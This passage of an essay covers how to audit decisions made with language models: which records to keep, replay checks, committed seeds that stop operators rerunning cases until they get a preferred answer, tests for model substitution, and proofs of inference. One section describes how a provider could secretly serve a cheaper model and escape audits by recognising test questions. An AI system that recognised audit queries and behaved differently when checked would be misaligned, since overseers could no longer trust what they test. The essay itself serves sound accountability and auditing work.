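| Item | What a challenger can test with it |
|---|---|
| The input, as the model received it | Whether the facts were right, and whether a program dropped or garbled part of the file |
| The full prompt, including instructions that the user never sees | Whether the question matched the rule, and whether another wording changes the answer |
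| The exact model version | Whether anyone validated this model, and which one to rerun |
| The settings and the seed | Whether the same run gives the same output again |
| Retrieved documents and tool results | Whether the model relied on a wrong or outdated source |
| Every run, including discarded ones | Whether the operator picked the answer it preferred |
| The output, as the model wrote it | Whether the decision letter matches it |
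| Human edits and overrides, with reasons | Who really made the decision |

For DNA software, the record should include the analyst's choices, such as the number of contributors and the peak thresholds, instead of a prompt. If a provider reveals token probabilities, they are worth keeping too, because the single-run check that Fu and colleagues suggest uses them.

The operator has to settle some of these items before the run. In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) propose that software developers set the prompt, model version, settings, tools and acceptance conditions in advance, then record the steps the model took and whether its result met those conditions. Setting the conditions first matters at least as much in decisions about people, since an employer who sets the pass mark after seeing the scores can choose who passes.

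Software can collect most of this automatically. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety-analysis tool that writes one file per run, listing the model, settings and seed, and logs every call to the model. An engineer who overrides a failed check must type a reason, which the tool stores.

Stored documents also let a challenger look for the text that could have produced an answer. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) gives the example of a model extracting the name of an officer who used force from a 35-page police file. The paper's program reruns the question on smaller and smaller parts of the file until removing any further sentence would change the answer. If the remaining passage is about someone else, the challenger has found the mistake. Asking the model to cite its own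 evidence is much less dependable. The passages that three models picked reproduced the answer only 53% to 74% of the time. The program's search costs about as much as the original query. It finds a passage that is enough to produce the answer, but the model may have used a different one.

Leaving one item out of the record can lead an auditor to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a benefits agency's software adds an instruction, which caseworkers never see, to treat the income condition as not met if a payslip is missing. An applicant has lost one payslip but supplies a bank statement showing the same salary, and the model refuses the claim. The agency keeps everything except the added instruction. An auditor reruns the case 100 times without it and gets 97 approvals, so the refusal looks like a fluke. With the instruction, the model would have refused the claim in 98 of 100 runs. The applicant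 will complain about bad luck, although the refusal came from a rule that affects everyone with a missing payslip.

*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) reports a mishap of this kind. The program that sent questions to Claude Sonnet 5 had picked up extra configuration from the computer it ran on. Two honest answers to the same question were 0.95 apart on a scale of difference in meaning. Alimoğlu later set the limit for an acceptable rerun at 0.608, so a checker using that limit would have rejected an honest answer.

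### Exact replay

In an exact replay, the checker runs the recorded request again and expects the identical output. This requires the same model, software, hardware, settings and seed, and a server that always adds numbers in the same order. If these conditions hold, one rerun is enough, and any difference means the record or the system is not what the operator says it is.

In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) developed a check for servers that do not meet the last condition. Many servers choose each token by adding random noise, multiplied by the temperature, to every token's score and picking the token with the highest total. The seed determines the noise. The checker feeds the recorded answer into a trusted copy of the model and works out which token the copy would have picked at each point. Because the copy always continues from the recorded text, an early difference does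 not change the later comparisons. In their tests, more than 98% of the tokens matched.

If a token in the copy differs from the one in the record, the gap between their totals shows whether rounding could be the cause. In the earlier benefits example, "regular" had a score of 11 and "irregular" a score of 10. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the seed adds noise of 0.30 and 1.25. The totals are then 11.30 and 11.25, so the copy picks "regular". If the record has "irregular", rounding could explain the difference, because the gap is only 0.05. With noise of 0.90 and 0.20, the gap would be 1.70, and the checker should suspect a different model, a different seed or an altered text. A mismatch caused by rounding is still useful to the applicant, because it shows that the two words were almost tied.

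This method works better for checking a service than for checking a single short decision. It needed up to 300 tokens to reliably detect a model whose weights the researchers had compressed to four bits each, and 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect subtler changes. A decision such as "refuse" is only one or two tokens long. The checker also needs the model's weights, so customers of a closed model cannot use the method themselves.

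### Statistical replay

If nobody can repeat the original run, a checker can run the case many times and ask whether the recorded output is typical. Suppose that the system has not changed and that the operator ran the case only once. The recorded run is then just one more run like the *n* new ones. If *k* of the new runs give the recorded answer, *k* + 1 of all the runs did, and the chance that the recorded run would be among them is

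(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1)

If a recorded refusal recurs in three of 99 new runs, the result is 4/100, or 4%, counting the recorded run. By the usual 5% standard, the refusal was not typical. The checker needs at least 19 new runs, because with fewer the result would be above 5% even if none of them matched the record.

A low probability does not prove misconduct, because an honest system gives a 4% answer 4% of the time, and the people who got the unlucky answers are the most likely to complain. To tell bad luck from manipulation, an auditor can test many cases chosen without regard to their outcome. If 200 applications each have a 20% chance of refusal in any run, running each one once should produce about 40 refusals, and rarely more than 55. An operator who ran every application twice and kept any refusal would produce about 72, because the chance of at least one refusal in two runs is 1 −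 0.8², or 36%. The surplus would show up even if the operator had deleted the discarded runs, though a change in the model since the original decisions could have the same effect.

For free text, Alimoğlu measured how much a recorded answer differed in meaning from several reruns and accepted it if the median difference was below a limit. This worked well when the wrong answer belonged to a different question. In a test on pairs of answers, the limit accepted 44 of 45 honest pairs and rejected 104 of 105 mismatched ones. But with five reruns, 27 of 29 answers fabricated for the right question passed. More reruns did not help, because they only made the estimate of the same difference more precise. A limit adapted to each case caught 19 of the 29. Comparing "approve" with "refuse" is simpler than comparing texts, but it has the same weakness. If a case usually ends in refusal, a refusal that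 somebody typed in without running the model will look typical.

### Rerunning until the answer suits

Like the prosecutor in the earlier example, an agency could rerun a case until it gets the answer it wants and keep only that run. A refusal that occurs in 2% of runs has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 100 runs. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) points out that even full access to the code, inputs and results would not expose this, because any outcome the system could have produced looks legitimate. A log does not protect against this either if the operator can rewrite it.

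Their solution is to take the choice of seed away from the operator. It uses a hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file but that reveals practically nothing about a long random one. Finding a different file with the same hash is practically impossible. A simple version works like this:

1. Before any cases arrive, the agency chooses a long random key, keeps it secret and publishes its hash.
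2. Each case gets a number that the agency cannot change afterwards.
3. The agency computes the seed for each case by hashing the key together with the case number.
4. It runs the case with that seed and records the result.
5. Later, it gives the key to an auditor, who checks it against the published hash, recomputes the seed and replays the decision.

The agency can still experiment in private, but it can no longer substitute a result it prefers. If the system produces a refusal in 2% of runs, the agency now has a 2% chance of getting one.

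An agency that could predict the case numbers might try thousands of keys and publish the hash of the one that gave the results it preferred. Kroll and colleagues would therefore mix in a random number from outside, such as one that the applicant writes on the form or one from the public series that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issues every few minutes. They also warn that if seeds depend on the order of decisions, an agency can reorder its cases to get results it prefers. It could do the same by re-registering an application under a new number.

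Language models open two more loopholes. A small change to the prompt can change the answer even with the same seed, so the agency must also commit to the prompt, model and settings in advance, and to the applicant's file before it can compute the seed. The scheme also depends on exact replay, because if the server's arithmetic varies with traffic, the same seed may produce different answers, and the operator can again rerun the model until it gets the one it wants.

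Kroll and colleagues apply their ideas to the US lottery that awards about 50,000 immigrant visas a year. The State Department's software got its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw, and some applicants suspected that the government was choosing the winners. Insiders have rigged other lotteries. For example, an employee of an American lottery association was convicted of installing software on the drawing computer and using what it revealed to buy winning tickets.

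A committed seed does not prove that the agency considered every real application or that it added no invented ones. It also does not show that the rule was lawful or sensible, because an agency can use fair seeds and still apply a discriminatory prompt to everyone. If the agency refuses to reveal its key, observers know that it broke the rules but not what it was hiding. Kroll and colleagues suggest presuming that the hidden information would count against the agency, much as American federal judges may do when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence.

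### Which model answered?

Replay also requires the original model. An agency that runs its own model can keep a copy. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Customers of a hosted service depend on the provider, which may retire a version within months. Nobody could realistically rebuild the retired version. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what that would take, including the training code and data, the random numbers drawn during training, and the same software and hardware. A customer who may have to defend decisions years later therefore needs a contract that requires the provider to keep old versions and run them for auditors.

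The provider may also serve a different model under the same name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could do this to save money, and how it could avoid detection by recognizing test questions or by mixing answers from the real model and a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that substitution was widespread among the unofficial resellers it audited. Honest mistakes can have similar effects. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

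Customers can test from outside whether a service has substituted a different model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares each answer from the service with many answers from a genuine local copy. If the models are the same, the service's answers should be spread evenly through the ranking of the copy's answers. Karvonen and colleagues note that this test struggles to detect models compressed to eight bits. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that needs only access to the official service, not a local copy. It asks about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where models differ in what they can recall. It caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine services. Sixteen is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to 17%.

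These tests show what a service is running today. Someone challenging a decision from last March needs to know what the service was running then, so the agency would have to run the tests regularly and keep the results.

### Proving that a model produced an answer

Cryptography can tie an answer to a model when the model produces it. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, similar to the hash of the key. It then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each answer. The proof shows, without revealing the weights, that the committed model turned this input into this output. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds but producing one is slow, partly because the proof has to account for every intermediate number in the calculation.

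Recent systems reduce the cost, usually by giving something up. *Sable* (2026) proves every step with cheaper arithmetic but does not keep the model secret. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lets a closed model run normally and afterwards proves a random sample of its steps. *TensorCommitments* (2026) commits to the model's internal values and checks only some of its layers. The table compares them with zkLLM, a system from 2024:

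| System | Model size | Provider's extra work | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Exact arithmetic |
| *Sable* | 32 billion | About 31 to 48 seconds for 2,000 tokens, at its measured rates | Secrecy of the model |
| Song | 0.6 billion | 450 seconds for one proof | Certainty about the steps it does not sample |
| *TensorCommitments* | 13 billion | About 0.1 seconds on a 10-second run | Layers it does not select, and small deviations |

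The researchers used different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable. The fastest system Xia and colleagues list, from the company Attestable, handles 53 tokens a second with a 31-billion-parameter model, so a 500-token decision letter would take about ten seconds. A proof that takes minutes can also be practical for a decision that someone will read days later. *NanoZK* (2026) is designed for medical, legal and regulatory decisions and for audit logs, rather than for live conversation.

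A provider does not have to prove every answer. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditor poses as an ordinary customer, receives an answer, then reveals who they are and demands a proof for it, so the provider cannot tell in advance which requests are audits. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) replaces a 388-second proof with a 5.8-millisecond commitment, and the provider reveals a few internal values on request. This method relies on those values being enough to tell different models apart. Secure chips that certify what they ran are also fast, but the customer has to trust the chip's maker.

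Sampling catches large-scale cheating but often misses small changes. Ten random checks will find at least one bad step 99.9% of the time if half of the steps are wrong, but less than 10% of the time if 1% are wrong. With Song's default settings, a provider could alter just under half of the tokens in an answer and still pass. Song chose these limits to catch providers that save money by using a cheaper model, and they work for that purpose. But they could miss a change made for another reason, such as adding "not" before "eligible" to reverse a decision. Song also says the system does not stop a provider from retrying its own random number, so an agency would still need a committed seed.

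### Duties to keep records, and reasons to limit them

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their life. Developers and the organizations that use the systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties now start in December 2027 for systems used in hiring, credit and benefits. The Act specifies the contents of the logs in detail only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. For other systems, the logs must cover events that help to identify risks and monitor operation, but the Act does not mention seeds or discarded runs.

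Six months may also be too short, since someone may learn only later that software was involved. American lenders must keep credit applications, and the information they used to evaluate them, for 25 months. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep the inputs and outputs of automated decision systems for four years. These records should include the results of discarded runs.

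Keeping full records creates privacy risks. The files may contain medical histories or criminal records, and European privacy law forbids organizations to hold personal data for longer than they need. The tool by Tetteh and colleagues reduces this risk by storing only hashes of prompts and answers unless the user asks for the full text. But a hash can only confirm a text that someone still has, so nobody can replay the case if the agency deletes the file. A plain hash can also reveal a short answer, because anyone can hash "approve" and "refuse" and see which one matches. To prevent this, the agency should add a secret random number before hashing. A better compromise is to encrypt the full record, restrict who can open it, and delete it when the time for a challenge has passed.

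Storage is a smaller problem. A 5,000-token file takes about 20 kilobytes as text, so a million cases would need about 20 gigabytes. *IMMACULATE* estimates that its more detailed log needs about one kilobyte per token, which would bring the total to about five terabytes.

Kroll and colleagues note that intruders often rewrite logs to hide what they did, and an operator has the same opportunity. Sending each entry to a separate system that the operator cannot edit, or publishing a hash of the log every day, would expose later changes. The key used to generate the random seeds must also stay secret until the decisions are final. An applicant who had the key and a copy of the model and prompt could test different versions of a CV until one passed.

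### A faithful record of a wrong answer

Replays, commitments and proofs can show how an output arose, but not that it was right. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which proves samples of the calculations in models with up to 70 billion parameters, warns that a commitment to a model does not establish the model's quality. Song likewise does not cover whether the information returned by outside tools is true. If an agency refuses an applicant because an employment database wrongly lists them as having a job, every exact replay will reproduce the refusal. If the agency has stored the database result, the applicant can at least find the error.

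## Is a decision arbitrary if another run would have gone the other way?

Suppose two people apply for the same benefit with identical files, and the agency's model approves such a file in 70% of runs. One is approved and the other is refused. Nothing about either person explains the difference. The refused applicant can complain about this even if nobody knows which answer was right. This complaint differs from a claim of discrimination, since the unlucky run could have happened to anyone.

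An audit can find discrimination without finding inconsistent decisions, or the reverse. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models rewrite 1,000 complaints by American consumers about financial companies in 36 styles, imitating writers of different ages, places, education and social class, with instructions to keep every fact. Three AI systems then decided whether each complaint deserved money, some other remedy or nothing. The share of complaints that won money never differed by more than half a percentage point between groups, but two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. Some rewrites had changed a fact that mattered (two other models flagged 3.3% and 11.7% of those they checked), but decisions also varied among rewrites that neither had flagged.

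Priest then converted the complaints into one plain style before a model decided them. With GPT-4o-mini, this shrank the gap by education by 94% and the gap by social class by 87%, but individual decisions became no more stable. An agency that fixes a bias may therefore still give people different answers for no reason.

### Treating like cases alike

The most familiar objection is that officials must treat like cases alike, and the two applicants were alike in every respect. The agency could reply that it did treat them alike, because each had the same 70% chance. That defence is good only where a lottery is an acceptable way to decide.

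Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, doubt that the principle adds much. They argue that people are alike only with respect to some purpose. A tall man and a short woman, for example, may be equally good at making widgets but not at basketball. If an employer's software picks only one of two equally good widget makers, the employer has used a worse tool than it could have. The rejected person can then complain only that the employer failed to pursue its own interests efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to think it has a duty to do so. An employer may still wrong applicants by breaking a promise about how it will choose, or by rejecting them for their race, but they don't think arbitrariness is what makes these acts wrong.

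Their argument assumes that an algorithm always gives the same result for the same input. They say a program with some randomness is still reproducible at a higher level of abstraction, which is the 70% reply again. That reply may be enough for a private employer that promised nothing. It is less convincing if the employer told applicants it would assess their qualifications, because the argument's exception for promises would then apply.

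Creel and Hellman do worry about one system shutting the same person out everywhere. Suppose ten employers use the same screening software. If it always rejects a particular applicant, all ten employers will. If it rejects that applicant in 80% of independent runs, the chance of ten rejections is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. An operator who removes run-to-run variation could therefore make things worse for people whom the system usually misjudges. Creel and Hellman would add randomness by keeping several equally accurate models and picking one at random for each decision. Leaving employers to buy from different vendors may achieve less, because models tend to make the same mistakes, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025).

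Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, go further and argue that fairness sometimes requires a lottery. They start from the philosopher John Broome's definition of a claim as a reason why fairness requires that someone get a good. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, simply giving it to one of them ignores the other's claim, while a lottery at least gives both a chance. Broome would also hold a lottery if one claim were slightly stronger, but would give that patient better odds. Jain and colleagues illustrate this with survival chances of 51% and 49%. But they accept the philosopher Brad Hooker's objection that a lottery between very unequal claims would be unfair, for example if the survival chances were 99% and 1%.

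They therefore suggest a lottery only among people near the cut-off. With 100 training places and 400 applicants, the top 50 would get places outright and the next 100 would enter a lottery for the other 50. When Jain and colleagues tried this on Swiss data about unemployed people, the programme became only 0.8% worse at selecting those who would otherwise have stayed out of work for at least a year. In simulations with at least three organizations choosing from the same applicants, the share of people rejected by every organization fell by more than 20% when the organizations accepted a 2% loss of this kind.

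### A benefit, a place and a conviction

A person who meets the legal conditions for a benefit is entitled to it, whatever happens to anyone else. Broome distinguishes such rights from claims, and a chance of getting what one is owed does not satisfy a right. An agency that refuses an entitled person in 30% of runs fails that person in those runs just as an agency that always refuses does. Creel and Hellman's argument is no defense for the agency, because they limit it to fields without specific criteria, such as hiring and lending, while an agency applying a statute has specific criteria and no private aims that it could merely be pursuing badly.

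If neither of the two identical applicants was entitled to approval, the mistake was approving one of them. The refused applicant can then fairly complain about unequal treatment but cannot demand to be wrongly approved as well.

A lottery is a defensible way to allocate scarce places, but the variation in a language model's answers makes a poor lottery. Jain and colleagues propose a lottery in which applicants with stronger claims have better odds. When a language model decides, an applicant's odds also depend on the model's temperature setting and on how busy the server is. Applicants do not know a draw is taking place and cannot check it. An organization that wants a lottery should score everyone as consistently as it can, then openly draw lots among those near the cut-off.

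Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice because a court judges each defendant separately instead of comparing claims. Creel and Hellman also set it apart, because the high stakes give courts a duty to be accurate. A single run of DNA software may determine whether the jury hears that the evidence is overwhelming or that it excludes the defendant, even though the software does not itself convict anyone. A laboratory cannot excuse a bad run on the grounds that every defendant had the same chance of getting one.

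### Drawing lots once for everyone

An operator could answer the original complaint by using the same seed for every applicant on a server that gives repeatable results, so that identical files always get the same decision. But somebody chose that seed, and a different seed would have refused different people. Fixing the seed amounts to holding one lottery before anyone applies, and the people who lose it will be refused again whenever they reapply with the same file.

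The same can happen with a system that uses no randomness when it runs. Developers usually start training a neural network from random numbers, and two networks that differ only in those starting numbers can be equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured it in medical imaging. For each of twenty combinations of image type and network design, they trained 50 models, changing only the random starting values of the last layer. All but two of these 1,000 models were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best model for the same combination.

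Yet the models often disagreed about particular images. The answer depended on the choice of model for 1.2% of blood cell images with one design and 50% of breast ultrasounds with another. The ultrasound test set had only 156 images, so some of those models may really have been better than others, but a hospital with the same test results would have had no good way to tell which.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found less disagreement with RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether someone will return to prison after release. Singh and Castillo built 78 alternative scoring formulas with similar accuracy and tried them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two formulas picked at random agreed about a given person 91% of the time, but for about 30% of the people, at least one of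 the 78 disagreed with the rest. Most of these people had scores near the cut-off. Any one formula would give them the same label every time, but a similarly accurate formula would have given some of them a different label.

*Observational Multiplicity* (2025) asks whether choosing one model by a standard procedure resolves such disagreements or just hides them. For the person affected, it mostly hides them, because rerunning the chosen model will never reveal that another was just as good. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) object to repeatable language models on similar grounds, arguing that a single fixed answer conceals how often the model would have produced a different one, including rare but dangerous answers. This is a good reason to test a model with many seeds but a weak reason to make official decisions impossible to replay, since an operator can fix the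 seed for the official run and still use new ones in testing.

### People are inconsistent too

Defenders of these systems often reply that human decisions vary too, and the evidence supports them. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates in the Texas county that includes Houston on whether to release people without cash bail. The same magistrate decided similar cases the same way 76% of the time, while different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. The researchers report that one pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

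These figures probably overstate how much depends on chance. The researchers matched similar cases using court data, which may have left out relevant differences that the magistrates saw. They also read the records for a sample of decisions that no simple formula could predict and found an explanation for each one, such as a data-entry error, a charge in another county or something that came up at the hearing. The matched cases were probably not a typical mix either. Magistrates refused release without cash bail in 82.5% of all cases, so two magistrates refusing it at random at that rate would have agreed 71% of the time.

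Fingerprint examiners are a cleaner comparison because researchers can show them the same prints twice. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* retested 72 examiners after about seven months. They repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changes were to "inconclusive".

An agency that replaces an official with a language model is therefore changing a process that already involved chance. To find out whether the change adds or removes chance, the agency would have to compare two runs of the model with one official deciding the same file twice, and two different models with two officials. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, warns that such comparisons are difficult because experiments that give people and software the same information are unrealistic, while in studies of real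 cases it is hard to isolate what is being compared.

Human inconsistency does not justify variation that an operator could cheaply remove. A magistrate cannot forget a case and decide it afresh five times, but an operator can run a model five times for very little money. Human inconsistency is also not a substitute for a fair lottery because, as Jain and colleagues point out, social biases often concentrate officials' bad decisions on the same groups instead of spreading them according to the strength of each person's claim.

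### Voting

The simplest remedy is to run the system five times and take the majority answer. If the runs are independent and each has a probability *p* of being right about a particular case, the majority is right with probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The table also gives the chance that two people with that same file would get different decisions. If each decision has a chance *q* of being right, this is 2*q*(1 − *q*).

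| One run is right | Majority of five is right | Identical files differ, one run each | Identical files differ, majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.1% | 18% | 2% |
| 70% | 83.7% | 42% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 16.3% | 42% | 27% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 18% | 2% |

Taking a majority vote across runs does not help with a case that the system gets right half the time. If the system is usually wrong about a case, voting makes the decision more consistent but less likely to be right.

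This is why voting often improves overall accuracy less than the 70% row suggests. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time on average, but its cases fall into four groups. It is always right on 50% of them, right in 80% of runs on another 20%, right in 40% of runs on another 10%, and always wrong on the remaining 20%. Taking the majority of five runs would raise its accuracy to only 72%.

Averaging over different wordings as well as repeated runs doesn't necessarily help much. When Priest rewrote each complaint in three standard styles and averaged the outcomes, disagreement about money fell by less than one percentage point.

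### Acting only on agreement

An agency can instead act only when several answers agree, and send the other cases to a person. Chejarla's three-way check used a reworded prompt and a second company's model. All the answers agreed on 70.1% of the benchmark questions, and 5.4% of those answers were wrong, compared with 23.6% of the main answers overall. For every 1,000 questions, the system would act on 701 and get about 38 of them wrong. Reviewers would receive the other 299, of which the model had got about 198 wrong and 101 right.

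Requiring five runs of the same model to agree was less effective. The system could act on slightly more questions (72.5%), but 7.9% of those answers were wrong. Lockfisch and colleagues found a similar problem with models that differed only in their random start. Acting only on unanimous answers improved accuracy, but every model still gave the same wrong answer for some chest X-rays.

Acting only when answers agree does not remove chance. When Chejarla repeated the calls, 5.2% of questions moved between automatic action and review. An applicant is much better off being sent to a human reviewer by chance than being refused by chance, but only if the agency has enough reviewers. Chejarla warns that without staff, the review queue becomes "a silent drop", and an applicant whose file nobody opens has in effect been refused. The benchmark questions had known answers and were mostly about mathematics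 and general knowledge, so the error rates may be quite different for benefit claims or job applications.

Where a wrong decision mainly harms the person concerned, the agency can resolve disagreements in that person's favour. Singh and Castillo gave each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of their 78 formulas produced. Compared with the average single formula from an earlier stage of their work, this wrongly labelled about 200 fewer people as likely to return to prison, but missed about 80 more who did return. They compare the rule to the principle that doubt should favour the accused, but accept that it reduces public safety. The rule would not work where places are scarce, because giving one applicant the benefit of the doubt takes a place from another.

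### Who may order another run?

If a claimant has a 20% chance of approval each time, five independent tries give a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of at least one approval. An agency that may rerun approvals has the opposite advantage, because a claimant with an 80% chance of approval each time has only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of five approvals in a row. Choosing when to stop can therefore affect the outcome more than anything in the claimant's file.

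| Rule | Model approves the file in 20% of runs | Model approves the file in 80% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| One run decides | 20% approved | 80% approved |
| Claimant may try up to five times | 67% approved | 99.97% approved |
| All five runs must approve | 0.03% approved | 33% approved |
| Majority of five runs decides | 6% approved | 94% approved |
| Five runs, and a person decides if they disagree | 67% go to a person | 67% go to a person |

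Unlimited retries would help people who were entitled to the benefit but refused it by chance. They would also help people who were not entitled, and in both groups they would favour those with the time and advice to keep applying. When places are scarce, they would improve persistent applicants' chances and reduce everyone else's.

The last three rules in the table fix the number of runs in advance, so neither side can stop when it likes the answer. Requiring five approvals is hard to justify for a benefit that people have a right to, because it refuses most people whom the model usually approves. A majority vote takes little work but makes the model's usual answer almost final, whether or not it is right. Sending disagreements to a person is the only rule here that adds new judgment about the file. It takes a lot of staff time for the files in the table, but files far from the pass mark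 will rarely produce a disagreement. Publishing a commitment to the seeds beforehand can prevent hidden reruns, but it cannot make any of these rules fair.

Mandl and colleagues propose that in software development the model's work may vary as long as the test for accepting it stays fixed. Two runs may then produce different results that both pass, which they treat as a question of robustness, not a failure of control. This makes sense for code, since two programs that pass every relevant test may serve equally well. But an approval and a refusal can both pass a check that the answer is complete, cites the right rule and gives reasons, and they are not interchangeable for the applicant. For high-stakes uses, which would surely include a decision about someone's income, Mandl and colleagues suggest comparing several runs or adding human review.

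Analysts who use DNA software also need a rule for reruns. Suppose a laboratory reports only likelihood ratios above 1,000, and a suspect's results centre on 500 and vary as much as TrueAllele's did in the Virginia cases. A single run would exceed 1,000 about 16% of the time, but at least one of five runs would do so 59% of the time. An analyst who kept rerunning the program until it gave a reportable result could believe in good faith that the earlier runs had failed. If the ratio were in the trillions, picking the highest of five runs would hardly matter.

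Laboratories should be allowed to rerun an analysis, because longer walks corrected the false exclusions for the mixtures C02 and H06. But a laboratory might rerun only the results it finds surprising. If it repeats exclusions of suspects but accepts every inclusion, it will correct only the mistakes that favour the defence. It should decide in advance which warning signs require a rerun, apply them whichever side the result helps, and disclose every run. It can also require the rerun to use a longer walk, which gives it a reason to prefer the new result. An agency that simply reruns a language model has no such reason to prefer the second output.
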